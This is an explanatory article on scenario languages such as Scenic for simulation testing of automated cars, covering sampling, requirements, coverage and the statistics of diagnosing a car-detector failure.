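# Scenario languages for testing autonomous driving in simulation, and what they teach about testing learned agents

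## Simulated driving tests and the terms they use

A simulated driving test puts the software of an automated car into a computer-generated world of roads, vehicles, pedestrians and weather, and records what the car does. Developers run such tests alongside drives on public roads and staged trials on closed tracks, because a simulator can produce a dangerous situation on demand and repeat it without hurting anyone. Testers use a scenario language to write a short program that tells the simulator which road users appear, what they do, and how far each speed, distance or rain setting may vary. Two examples are Scenic, in which a program describes a distribution of scenes, and OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the industry body ASAM.

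The system under test is the software, network or agent being examined, and the ego vehicle is the car it drives. The system's operational design domain is the range of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as dry motorways by day or one city's streets below 30 miles an hour. A tester wants to know how the system behaves across the whole domain, including in conditions that a test driver would meet once in a lifetime.

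### Why road miles cannot settle the matter

The alternative to simulation is to drive autonomous cars on real roads and count the crashes. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that would take in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*, published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They compared autonomous cars with the human record in 2013, when 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

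If an automated fleet has a probability F of a fatal crash in any one mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. For human drivers, F is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. If the fleet were exactly as deadly, its probability of driving n miles without a fatal crash would fall to 5% at n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or about 275 million miles. A tester who saw no fatal crashes over that distance could therefore claim with 95% confidence that the fleet's true rate is lower than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

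That is the favorable case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive until about 96 people had died. That would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more frequent, at 77 per 100 million miles in police reports, so the formula used for the no-death case requires only about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

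Fleets have grown a great deal since then. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers over the same distance. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study that found a smaller but still large gap over about 50 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total also combines many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics, and it accumulated those miles after putting the cars into service. A developer deciding whether to release a new version therefore has no such record for that version.

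The calculation assumes that nothing is known about the car except its mileage. A contributor to a system-safety mailing list, in a thread titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reasonably objected that no one would build a car knowing so little about it, and that the better question is how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence developers already had before the car went on the road. But developers still need evidence for that earlier confidence, and tests in simulation are one possible source.

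### What a simulator lets a tester set and read

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal Engine, software made for video games. Its server simulates the world, and a client, usually a script the tester writes, sends the server commands and requests data from it.

The commands cover most of what a scenario needs. CARLA's *Python API Reference* lists calls that place a vehicle or pedestrian at an exact position, switch a traffic light, change how long it stays green, or freeze it. Weather is set as a group of numbers. *carla 0.14.1*, a library for controlling the simulator from the Rust programming language, has separate fields for cloud, rain, puddles, wind, fog, road wetness and the sun's angle. Each quantity a tester can set this way is called a parameter.

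The client can also query the simulator for the true position, velocity and acceleration of every object, and the true state of every light. The system under test normally gets none of this and must work from simulated cameras and other sensors. If its vision network places a car 30 meters ahead and the simulator has that car at 22, the tester can see the 8-meter error directly. Finding that error on a public road takes a second set of instruments and a lot of labor.

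CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step* explains that by default the server runs as fast as it can without waiting for the client, so a slow driving program may react late merely because the computer was busy. In synchronous mode, the server waits for the client's signal before each step. The tester also fixes how much simulated time each step covers, for instance 0.05 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 1.4 meters. Scenic turns on both settings when it runs a scenario in CARLA. Background traffic also makes random choices, which can differ between runs. CARLA's *What better way to round off the year* (2020) introduced a seed, a starting number for the random generator, which makes the component that steers the traffic repeat the same choices on every run, but only in synchronous mode.

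*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) tested whether simulated runs repeat. The researchers sent cars and pedestrians along fixed paths at a T-junction in CARLA 0.9.6, in synchronous mode with a step of 0.05 seconds, and ran each of six tests 1,000 times under various computer loads. Pedestrians on their own repeated their paths to within a trillionth of a meter. Where two cars passed without touching, the worst spread (standard deviation) between runs was 3 cm. Where a car struck a pedestrian, it was 59 cm, nearly all of it after the impact. When the researchers discarded everything after a collision and kept the load at 75% or less, the spread stayed under their tolerance of 1 cm in all six tests.

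In their early trials, 997 of 1,000 repeats of one test were practically identical, and three were off by about 10 cm or more. A tester who ran the test only a hundred times would have had a roughly three-in-four chance of missing the problem. That version is old, and its exact figures may not carry over to a current one. A simulator that repeats perfectly can still be wrong about real tires and pedestrians, and only a comparison with a physical car can show whether it is.

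### One cut-in at three levels

A scene is the state of everything at a single moment, including the road, the weather, and each moving object. A scenario describes how scenes unfold over time. Usage varies a little; in Scenic, a scenario is a probability distribution over starting scenes and over what the other road users do.

People also use "scenario" for descriptions that vary widely in precision. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes three levels of precision, because no single description suits every stage of a car's development. The safety experts who list hazards early on need plain language they can argue over, the engineers who write requirements need ranges of numbers, and a test machine needs an exact value for every parameter.

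The three work at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and they thank the members of PEGASUS, a project that the German economics ministry funded to establish how to test highly automated driving. The levels became part of that project's method, and *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning Systems* (2018) describes PEGASUS as defining each of its scenarios at all three. The aim was to stop relying on counting miles. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the approach as splitting a vast continuous space of situations into manageable pieces.

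In a cut-in, a car moves into the lane just ahead of the ego vehicle. The functional scenario describes this in a sentence, such as "On a straight two-lane motorway, a slower car in the left lane moves into the right lane in front of the ego vehicle." Anyone can read this description, but a computer cannot run it. The logical scenario names the parameters and gives each a range. The concrete scenario gives each parameter a single value. A tester can draw as many concrete scenarios from one logical scenario as the budget allows.

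| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario A | Concrete scenario B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 80–130 km/h | 110 km/h | 120 km/h |
| Speed of the other car | 60–120 km/h, always below the ego vehicle's | 90 km/h | 80 km/h |
| Gap when it crosses the lane marking | 5–60 m | 25 m | 10 m |
| Sideways speed | 0.5–2 m/s | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

Scenarios A and B share a functional description but little else. In A, the ego vehicle closes the gap at about 5.6 m/s, and braking at once requires a deceleration of only 0.6 m/s² to avoid the other car, which a passenger would hardly notice. In B, it closes at 11 m/s over 10 meters, and braking at once requires about 6 m/s², a hard stop. Waiting half a second uses up more than half the gap and raises the requirement to nearly 14 m/s², which is beyond ordinary tires on a dry road. Handling A is therefore very weak evidence that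 a system can handle B, and a crash in B may reveal very little about the system, since even a short delay makes it impossible to brake in time.

Menzel and colleagues let a logical scenario include conditions between parameters, such as the one in the table's second row that the other car must be slower. It can also include correlations between parameters and a probability distribution for each range, so that samples can resemble real traffic. The number of samples quickly becomes a problem. Ten values for each of the four parameters make 10,000 concrete scenarios, and adding rain and the height of the sun, again at ten values each, makes a million. Coverage is how much of such a space the tests have reached, and there is no agreed figure for how much is enough.

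### Rules, margins and the search for failures

A concrete scenario leaves out what the ego vehicle ought to do, so a test also needs a specification, a precise rule that a run either satisfies or violates. For the cut-in, the specification could be that the ego vehicle must always stay more than 2 meters behind the car ahead of it in its lane.

A distance rule can also give a finer result than pass or fail. The robustness value, usually written ρ, is the smallest gap during the run minus 2 meters. A run whose closest approach was 18 meters has ρ = +16, one that came within 1.5 meters has ρ = −0.5, and a collision has ρ = −2. A positive value means that the run satisfied the rule, a negative value means that it violated the rule, and the size gives the margin. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) use a value of this kind, computed from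 rules in a formal logic of time. The larger this value is, the more a run would have to change before it broke the rule.

Falsification is a search of the parameter space for runs that violate the specification. A sampler picks the parameter values for each run, either at random or by using the robustness values of earlier runs to move toward parts of the space where the system comes closer to a violation.

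If a simulator's runs of the same test differ by 0.59 m, a margin of +0.3 m could turn negative on the next run. The rule may also be too simple. It gives −2 to both a gentle bump and a crash at 100 km/h, and a car that never leaves its parking space would score well.

### Features that always go together

A distance rule establishes what the ego vehicle did, but not why. For hand-written software, an engineer can often find the reason in the code. A learned driver learns its responses from examples, and nobody wrote down which features of those examples it should respond to.

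Suppose that in every cut-in in the training data the other car flashed its indicator before it moved over, and that the agent learned to brake. The indicator and the sideways movement are confounded features, meaning that they always vary together, so we cannot tell from the agent's behavior on such data which one it responds to. If it responds to the indicator, it has learned a shortcut, which means that it relies on a feature that accompanied success in training instead of the one its designers intended, a car entering its lane. It will do well on any test drawn from the same recordings, however large, but it will fail to brake when a driver changes lanes without signaling.

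Only a test that separates the two features can show which of them the agent responds to. In one run, the other car flashes its indicator but stays in its lane. In a second run, it moves over without indicating. An agent that responds only to the indicator brakes only in the first run, one that responds only to the movement brakes only in the second, and one that responds to either feature alone brakes in both.

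A simulator can produce such runs easily, provided that the logical scenario allows them. But a scenario that copies the correlations of real traffic will pair the indicator with the lane change almost every time, so ten thousand samples from it may contain only a handful of runs in which one occurs without the other.

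## Scenic, a language in which a program describes a distribution of scenes

What simulated runs can reveal depends on the distribution they are drawn from. In Scenic, the tester writes that distribution as a short program. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, first described the language in a technical report in April 2018. A year later, Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) presented it in *Scenic*, a paper at the programming languages conference PLDI, as a way to generate images of traffic for training and testing neural networks that detect cars. That version could describe only still scenes. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) added road users that move and react in a longer paper, also titled *Scenic*.

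Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, so a program can make random choices and state conditions that the result must meet. Each run produces one sample scene. This lets a tester generate many believable scenes, whereas placing each car by hand produces only a few, and placing cars purely at random leaves many facing sideways and some overlapping. Statisticians mostly use probabilistic languages to infer the likely causes of data, but a tester runs a Scenic program forward to generate scenes. A Scenic program can serve as a logical scenario, and it can also express geometric relations that a table of ranges cannot.

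### The badly parked car, line by line

One example program in the 2020 paper produces a badly parked car as another driver would see it. Its first line loads a library for Grand Theft Auto V, the video game that the Berkeley group used as a simulator to get realistic images. The program then creates the ego vehicle, which carries the camera.

```
ego = Car
```

`Car` is a class, a library template that supplies a default for everything the line leaves out. The default position is a point chosen uniformly at random from the game's mapped roads, and the default heading is the direction of traffic at that point. The library also chooses one of 13 car models at random, which determines the car's width and length, and chooses a color according to how common each color is on real cars.

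```
spot = OrientedPoint on visible curb
```

An `OrientedPoint` is a position with a direction. `visible curb` is the part of the curb that the ego vehicle can see, and Scenic picks a random point on it. The point takes the traffic direction that the library stores for the curb, so "left of the spot" has a definite meaning.

```
badAngle = Uniform(1.0, -1.0) * Range(10, 20) deg
```

`Range(10, 20)` draws any number between 10 and 20 with equal probability, and `Uniform(1.0, -1.0)` picks either 1.0 or −1.0. Multiplying them gives an angle of 10 to 20 degrees in either direction. With a single range from −20 to 20, half of the cars would be within 10 degrees of straight and so not especially badly parked.

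```
Car left of spot by 0.5,
    facing badAngle relative to roadDirection
```

This creates the parked car. `left of spot by 0.5` leaves half a meter between the spot and the car's right side. `roadDirection` is a vector field that gives the direction of traffic at every point on the map. Without `relative to roadDirection`, Scenic would measure the angle from north, and the car would point roughly north on every street. Programs for the current version of Scenic put `new` before each object, as in `new Car`.

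A tester can also start from a scene in which every value is fixed, such as a recorded failure, and generate close variants of it. The `mutate` statement does this by adding random noise to the objects' positions and headings, with default standard deviations of 1 meter and 5 degrees.

### The order in which Scenic computes properties

Phrases such as `left of spot by 0.5` are specifiers. A specifier takes the values of some properties and returns the values of others. To leave half a meter between the curb and the side of the car, Scenic has to place the car's center half a car's width farther out, and the width depends on the model. For a car 1.8 meters wide, the center is 1.4 meters from the spot. In an ordinary programming language, the tester would have to sample the model, look up its width, compute the position and then create the car, and a car described differently would need a different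 sequence of steps. In Scenic, the tester can list the specifiers in any order.

Scenic then finds the right order itself. It collects the properties that the specifiers set, reports an error if two specifiers set the same one, and fills in the rest from the class defaults. It then builds a graph of which properties depend on which, and sorts it so that each property comes after those it depends on. For the parked car, the order is model, width, position, heading. The heading comes last because it depends on the direction of traffic at the car's position.

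If the arrows form a loop, no order exists and Scenic reports an error. This happens if a tester places a car `left of` a bare pair of coordinates and adds `facing roadDirection`. The coordinates have no direction, so "left" depends on the car's own heading, but the heading depends on a position that Scenic has not yet computed. The parked car avoids this problem because `spot` has its own direction. `left of spot` also gives the car that direction as a provisional heading, which `facing` overrides.

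### Road users that act

Still scenes are enough to test a network that detects cars, but testing a cut-in requires a moving car. Scenic calls an object that acts over time a dynamic agent. The agent's behavior is a function that runs alongside the simulation and chooses its actions. At each time step, a `take` statement issues actions, such as a steering angle or a brake setting, and pauses the function. Scenic sends all agents' actions to the simulator, which advances the world by one step. Scenic then reads back every object's position and speed before the functions resume. A `do` statement runs another behavior inside the current one.

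A tester who had already written a lane change called `MoveIntoEgoLane` could program the car that cuts in like this:

```
behavior CutIn(trigger):
    done = False
    try:
        do FollowLaneBehavior()
    interrupt when (distance from self to ego) < trigger and not done:
        do MoveIntoEgoLane()
        done = True
    interrupt when self.distanceToClosest(Pedestrian) < 8:
        take SetBrakeAction(1)
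```

The code under `try` makes the car follow its lane by default. Scenic checks both `interrupt` conditions at the start of every step. When the ego vehicle comes within the trigger distance of the car, Scenic suspends lane following and starts the lane change. A later `interrupt` takes priority over an earlier one. If a pedestrian comes within 8 meters of the car halfway through the lane change, the car brakes fully until the pedestrian is farther away, then continues the lane change from where it stopped. After the lane change, the car goes back to following its lane. Without the variable `done`, the ego vehicle would probably still be within the trigger distance at that point, and the car would start the lane change again.

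When one `try` block runs inside another, the outer block's interrupts take priority. A tester can therefore add a sudden stop to a driving behavior from a library without editing the original. The trigger distance can also be random. For example, `Car with behavior CutIn(Range(10, 40))` draws a new distance for each scene.

Formally, each sample from a Scenic program consists of a starting scene and a policy. The scene gives a value to every property of every object and to global settings such as the weather. The policy maps the history of scenes to the agents' next actions, and may be random. The sample does not include trajectories, because they depend on the simulator's physics and the system under test. In the journal version of the paper, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2022) call the scene and policy together a concrete scenario, though the other cars in it still react to the ego vehicle.

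### What a requirement discards

By default, Scenic requires that every object lie within the workspace (the area where the program may place things), that no two objects overlap, and that the ego vehicle be able to see every object. The tester can add conditions with `require`. In one of the paper's examples, a second car is 20 to 40 meters ahead and has a field of view 30 degrees wide. Adding `require carB can see ego` keeps only scenes in which that car faces within 15 degrees of the camera.

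When a program uses `require`, Scenic discards every run that violates the condition and rescales the probabilities of the remaining runs to sum to one. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, x is then uniform between 0.5 and 1. In moving scenarios, a condition under `require always` must hold at every step, and one under `require eventually` must hold at one or more steps. A monitor, a function that runs alongside the scenario without controlling any agent, can enforce an order of events, such as two cars entering an intersection before a third. When a simulation breaks such a condition, Scenic abandons it and samples another.

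A requirement therefore determines which situations count as tests, whereas a specification sets the standard for the ego vehicle's behavior. If a tester wrote a safety distance as a `require always` condition, the program would discard every run in which the system came too close. A less obvious version of this mistake is to require that the ego vehicle eventually enter the intersection. This discards the runs in which an overcautious system stops short and stays there, so the tester never learns of that fault.

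Scenic also has soft requirements. `require[0.5]` enforces its condition with probability 0.5, as if by tossing a coin. Fremont and colleagues state that the condition will then hold with probability at least 0.5, but whether it does depends on when Scenic tosses the coin. Suppose a tenth of unconstrained scenes meet the condition. If Scenic tosses once per delivered scene and keeps the result until it finds an acceptable scene, the condition holds in all of one half of the scenes and a tenth of the other half, or 55% overall. If it tosses again at every attempt, then out of 200 attempts it keeps the 20 that meet the condition and rejects 90 of the other 180. The condition holds in 20 of the remaining 110, or 18%.

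The formal rules in the paper's appendix, read literally, imply the lower figure, because they normalize over all surviving runs together. A tester who relies on a soft requirement should count how often the condition holds in the scenes Scenic outputs.

### How a requirement ties two factors together

Discarding runs also has a side effect on the factors that the tester varies. Suppose that the ego vehicle follows another car at 10 or 20 m/s, at a distance of 15 or 30 meters. The tester considers a gap of less than one second unrealistic and rules it out:

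```
speed = Uniform(10, 20)
gap = Uniform(15, 30)
require gap / speed >= 1
```

| Speed | Gap | Gap in seconds | Probability before the requirement | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m | 1.5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 20 m/s | 15 m | 0.75 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 20 m/s | 30 m | 1.5 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The first two lines of the program make speed and gap independent. The requirement introduces a correlation of 0.5 between them, since every fast car now has the long gap but only half of the slow cars do. It also reduces the share of fast runs from half to a third.

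Suppose the system under test always fails at 20 m/s and never at 10 m/s, whatever the gap. A tester who groups the results by gap will find no failures at 15 meters and a 50% failure rate at 30 meters, and may conclude that the longer gap is more dangerous.

To avoid this, the tester can compare runs that differ in only one factor. The two speeds can be compared at 30 meters, and the two distances at 10 m/s. But no run combines the high speed with the short distance, so these tests cannot show whether a short distance matters more at high speed. The tester could instead draw the time gap at random, say from 1 to 3 seconds, and compute the distance from it. This makes the requirement unnecessary and keeps the time gap independent of speed, but the distance then grows with speed. Which quantities to keep independent depends on which ones the agent might be responding to.

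The built-in conditions can tie factors together in the same way, even if the tester writes no `require` statements. If the whole parked car has to stay on the road side of the curb, a car 1.8 meters wide and 4.5 meters long can turn only about 13.5 degrees before a corner crosses the curb, while a car of the same width but 3.6 meters long can turn about 17.5 degrees. The steeper angles in the program's range would then appear only with short cars.

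The `do choose` statement, which picks one of several smaller scenarios to run, can also make one factor depend on another, such as the kind of event on the kind of road. In one of the paper's examples, a car that runs a red light has weight 2, while a jaywalker and a parked car have weight 1 each. On a road without a shoulder the parked car is impossible, so the probability of the car running the red light rises from a half to two-thirds.

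Reusing a Scenic variable can completely confound two factors, because the variable holds a single sampled value. If x is `Range(0, 1)`, the pair `(x, x)` always lies on the diagonal of the square. A tester who used one variable for both rain and fog would never see one without the other. `resample(x)` draws a fresh value. Generating scenes takes little compute, so a tester can produce a thousand and look for such correlations before running any simulation.

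### Rejection sampling and pruning

Scenic enforces requirements on the starting scene by rejection sampling. It draws a complete scene, checks it, and draws again if the scene fails. This gives exactly the intended distribution, but if one scene in n passes, it takes n attempts on average. If the requirements contradict each other, the sampler never stops. Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed several hundred attempts at most, which took a few seconds.

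To waste fewer attempts, Scenic prunes the map before it samples, removing positions that are certain to fail. Fremont and colleagues explain in the journal version that Scenic first translates the program into a graph of random quantities and their dependencies, then searches the graph for patterns it can use. This is one reason why, unusually, an `if` statement outside a behavior may not depend on a random value.

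Pruning by containment discards positions where a car's center would be closer to the edge of the road than half the car's width. On a road 7 meters wide, the center of a car 1.8 meters wide has to lie in the middle 5.2 meters, which removes about a quarter of the positions. Pruning by orientation applies when a program restricts the angle and distance between two cars. If the program requires an oncoming car within 40 meters, Scenic keeps only the parts of each road within 40 meters of a stretch where traffic runs in roughly the opposite direction, so it discards most of a long one-way street.

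When pruning by size, Scenic finds stretches of road too narrow to hold a whole group of cars, such as three lanes of traffic side by side. It keeps only the parts of a narrow stretch that are close enough to another stretch for some of the group to be on that other stretch. Pruning by reachability uses limits on speed and time. For example, a car that has to reach an intersection within 10 seconds, at no more than 12 m/s, must start within 120 meters of it.

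These methods remove only positions that would have led to rejection, so the distribution of accepted scenes does not change. Fremont and colleagues found that pruning could cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more. Pruning helps less with conditions on what happens during a run, because Scenic has no model of the simulator's physics and does not analyze behaviors in this way. If a pedestrian breaks a requirement 20 seconds into a run, the tester has already had to simulate those 20 seconds.

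A program can also leave some values to an outside sampler, such as those in VerifAI, a Berkeley toolkit that uses the results of earlier runs to search for failures.

### Scenic 3 and the simulators it drives

Early versions of Scenic treated the world as flat and every object as a box. *GzScenic* (2021), a paper on generating scenes for the robot simulator Gazebo, noted that Scenic could not arrange objects in three dimensions. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2023) introduced the current major version, in which an object can have any three-dimensional shape. A robot vacuum can now be placed under a table, which Scenic 2 rejected as a collision because the two outlines overlap when seen from above.

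For driving, the more important change is how Scenic decides what the ego vehicle can see. Scenic 2 checked only whether the corners of an object's box lay within the field of view, so it would report a car hidden behind a building as visible. Scenic 3 traces rays from the viewer to the object and accounts for anything that blocks them. Vin and colleagues use this to generate labeled images of a car that approaches an intersection behind buildings and comes into view only at close range. Scenic 2 would have produced wrong labels, and users of earlier versions had to remove such images by hand.

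Scenic 3 also accepts requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about the order of events, with the operators `always`, `eventually`, `next` and `until`. The condition for the hidden car takes one line:

```
require (not ego can see car) until distance to car < 75
```

A condition on the order in which three cars enter an intersection took an eight-line monitor in Scenic 2 and now takes a single statement.

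Connecting a new simulator to Scenic requires a library that defines the simulator's objects and map, and code that passes scenes and actions between the two. The Berkeley group and its collaborators have connected Grand Theft Auto V, CARLA, LGSVL (another driving simulator), Webots for robots, and X-Plane for aircraft. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous driving, lists CARLA and MetaDrive among the driving simulators that Scenic now supports. A general driving library lets the same program run in more than one driving simulator, and the 2020 paper shows one program producing scenes in both CARLA and LGSVL.

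### Paracosm and GeoScenario

Other groups have designed scenario languages differently. Paracosm (Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues, 2019), developed mainly at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany, runs in the Unity game engine. Its cars and pedestrians respond to streams of events, and the tester gives each parameter a range or a list of values. Fremont and colleagues point out that it has no probability distributions, no equivalent of `require` and no interrupts. But its pedestrians could react to an approaching car when the published version of Scenic produced only still scenes, and it has its own measure of coverage. GeoScenario, an open format from the University of Waterloo in Canada, builds on OpenStreetMap files, so a tester can place vehicles and draw their paths on a map. It suits reproducing one encounter at one junction, while Scenic is better for generating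 many variants across a whole town. M-SDL, a commercial language that appeared after the first version of Scenic, also has requirements but makes probability distributions optional.

For parameters with a short list of values, Paracosm measures k-wise coverage, which is complete when every combination of values of any k parameters has occurred in at least one test. Ten on/off parameters have 1,024 combinations, but by the formula in the paper, about 92 random tests cover every combination of any three of them with 99% probability. With k = 2, this measure would show that the fast car in the example above never has the short gap. For continuous parameters, Paracosm measures coverage by dispersion, the size of the largest box in the parameter space that contains no tests.

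Majumdar and colleagues tried this on a small neural network that drove toward a pedestrian crossing the road. They varied the pedestrian's speed and how far away the car was when the pedestrian set off. After 100 random tests, the largest empty box took up 9.2% of the space. With a Halton sequence, a fixed procedure that spreads points evenly, it took up 4.1%. The evenly spread tests found 10 collisions and the random ones 7, a difference that could easily be chance. The collisions themselves are not surprising, because the network had trained only on pedestrians walking at 1 m/s and the tests ranged from 2 m/s to 10 m/s, a sprinter's pace.

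## Finding the feature that makes a neural network misread a car

The cause of a failure is sometimes clear, as when a network trained only on slow pedestrians hits fast ones, but more often a tester doesn't know which feature of the scene caused it. In the 2019 Scenic paper, Fremont and colleagues investigated such a failure in a network that detects cars in images. They wrote the failing scene as a program, varied some features while keeping the others fixed, and looked for the changes that made the failure go away.

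The network was SqueezeDet, a small detector published in 2017, so its scores don't show how well current detectors perform. For each image, it returns boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with a real car's box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. Precision is the fraction of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of real cars that have a correct box. The researchers averaged both over the images in a test set.

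The network trained on 4,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V, 1,000 each with one, two, three and four cars, all facing within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic. On 200 new images of the same kind, its precision was 83.1% and its recall 92.6%. In tests with fixed conditions, precision was 85.7% at noon in sunshine and 72.8% at midnight in rain, while recall stayed between 92% and 95%. The network therefore drew more wrong boxes at midnight in rain but missed no more cars than usual.

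Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set had too few rainy nights. But these two test sets differ in both time and weather, so the 13-point drop could come from darkness, rain, or both. Testing on dry nights and rainy middays as well would have separated the two effects.

### One car, three boxes

The debugging experiment started from one image in which the network had drawn three boxes for a single car, seen from behind at a slight angle. The network's precision on that image was 33.3% and its recall was 100%. Nine programs each kept most of the scene but let certain features vary, and each generated 150 images. Precision should rise when a program varies a feature that the failure depends on, and stay low otherwise.

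| Round | What the program let vary | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car model and color | 80.3% |
| 1 | Background | 50.5% |
| 1 | Small changes of position and heading | 62.8% |
| 2 | Position, with the car close to the camera | 53.1% |
| 2 | Position, at the same viewing angle | 58.9% |
| 2 | Position and viewing angle | 67.5% |
| 2 | Background, car model and color | 61.3% |
| 3 | Position, with the car close and at the same viewing angle | 52.4% |
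| 3 | Position and car model, with the car close | 58.6% |

Recall was at least 98.6% throughout, so almost all the failures were extra boxes. After the first round, the car's model and color looked most important, its exact position less so, and the background least. Scenic's `mutate` statement made the small changes in position, but in this program it also changed the color, so that result does not isolate the effect of position.

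The second round seemed to confirm that the car's model and color mattered, because varying them along with the background raised precision to 61.3%, from 50.5% with the background alone. Varying the viewing angle along with the position raised it to 67.5%, from 58.9% with the position alone. Precision stayed low when the car could move but had to remain near the camera, which suggested that distance from the camera was the part of its position that mattered.

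The last round tested that idea. At a fixed viewing angle, keeping the car close lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4%. Among close cars, varying the car model raised precision only from 53.1% to 58.6%. Fremont and colleagues concluded that car model, closeness and viewing angle all contributed to the failure, but that the model mattered little when the car was close.

### What 150 images can resolve

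These figures come without error bars, but a rough estimate is possible. On an image of one car, precision is 100% if the network draws one good box, 50% if it adds one extra box, and 33% if it adds two. Scores spread over that range have a standard deviation of about 30 points, so the average of 150 scores has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The difference between two such averages has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

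The effect of varying the model and color along with the background, 10.8 points, is larger than this margin. The effect of the viewing angle, 8.6 points, exceeds it only slightly. The effects in the last round, 6.5 points for closeness and 5.5 for the model of a close car, are both smaller. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the model of a close car matters little, not at all, or twice as much as measured.

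Choosing the starting image because it failed also biases the comparison. Almost any change to such an image will raise the score, since the network does better on most images. Comparing variants with each other is safer than comparing them with the original 33.3%.

### Changing one factor or crossing them

The first round followed the familiar experimental rule of changing one thing and holding everything else fixed. In *Do Interactions Matter?*, the statistician Box (1989) objected that many engineers learn this rule although it does not deal with interactions. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. In an example from *Multi-Factor Experiments*, a set of statistics lecture notes, manure may help one variety of corn more than another, and a farmer who tries it on only one variety will not find this out.

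A full factorial design tests every combination of the factors' values. With two factors at two values each, there are four combinations, and four of the nine variants happen to form such a square. (This assumes that the program for close cars left the viewing angle free, as its description suggests.)

| | Viewing angle as in the failing image | Any viewing angle |
|---|---|---|
| Car close to the camera | 52.4% | 53.1% |
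| Car at any distance | 58.9% | 67.5% |

Averaged over both columns, closeness lowers precision by about 10 points, with a margin of about 5. This is stronger evidence for closeness than the single comparison in the last round, because the square uses 600 images instead of 300. The case for viewing angle is now weaker. Its average effect is just under 5 points, about the size of the margin, and nearly all of it comes from the variants in which the car could be far away.

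Fremont and colleagues report an interaction between car model and closeness, but their experiments lack one of the results needed to establish it. They varied the model of close cars, but none of their nine programs varied the model of a car that could be at any distance. Without that result, nobody can say that the model matters *less* for close cars. The program for general one-car images nearly provides it, but the paper gives no separate score for those images.

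The model and color of a close car also seem to matter a lot in the original spot. With the background fixed, varying them raised precision from 33.3% to 80.3%. Color could explain the difference, since the program that varied the model of close cars left color alone. The background may also interact with the car. Changing the background raised precision from 33.3% to 50.5% for the original car, but lowered it from 80.3% to 61.3% for cars of random model and color. The original background was therefore worse than average for the original car but better than average for the others, so ranking the background as the least important feature misses much of its effect.

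A factorial design with about the same number of images would have settled more of this. It would vary five factors (model, color, background, distance and viewing angle), each either kept as in the failing image or drawn at random. With 42 images for each of the 32 combinations, it would use 1,344 images, compared with 1,350 for the nine variants. Because every image would contribute to the estimate for every factor, the margin of error on a single factor's effect would fall from 7 points to about 3, and on an interaction between two factors from about 10 to about 6.

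Scenic makes such a design easy because a program can sample each factor independently and record the values. But the number of combinations doubles with each added factor, so testers with many factors usually settle for a covering array, a smaller set of tests that includes every pair of values at least once.

Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer defend one-factor plans in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design*, judging them by how much they improve a product instead of by how precisely they estimate each effect. Using data from 27 published factorial experiments, they simulated plans that adapt after each result and mapped the expected gain against experimental error and the strength of the interactions. Fremont and colleagues also chose each round based on the one before, and they wanted to improve a detector. A rough diagnosis may be enough for that purpose,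 but it is a poor basis for claims about which feature the network responds to.

### Retraining on the suspected cause

Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on images with the suspected features. One program produced images of a single car of any model close to the camera, and a narrower one also required a shallow viewing angle. In each case, they replaced 400 one-car images, a tenth of the training set. For comparison, they also tried ordinary image augmentation by cropping, flipping and blurring copies of the one failing image. They tested each network on 400 general images.

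| Replacement for 400 training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9% | 92.7% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred copies | 78.7% | 92.1% |
| Close cars | 87.4% | 91.6% |
| Close cars at a shallow angle | 84.0% | 92.1% |

The copies probably hurt performance because the network overfitted to slight variants of a single picture. Training on close cars raised precision by 4.5 points and lowered recall by one point. Also restricting the viewing angle removed most of the gain in precision, which Fremont and colleagues attribute to overfitting to the narrow range of angles. The loss is also consistent with the square above, where closeness had a clear effect and the effect of the angle was doubtful.

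A better score after retraining is still weak evidence for the diagnosis. The researchers report results on the general test set but not on the nine variants, where a successful repair should show up most clearly. They also did not retrain on a feature that the variants had seemed to rule out as a cause, such as an unusual background. If that had improved the score as much, the gain would have had little to do with closeness.

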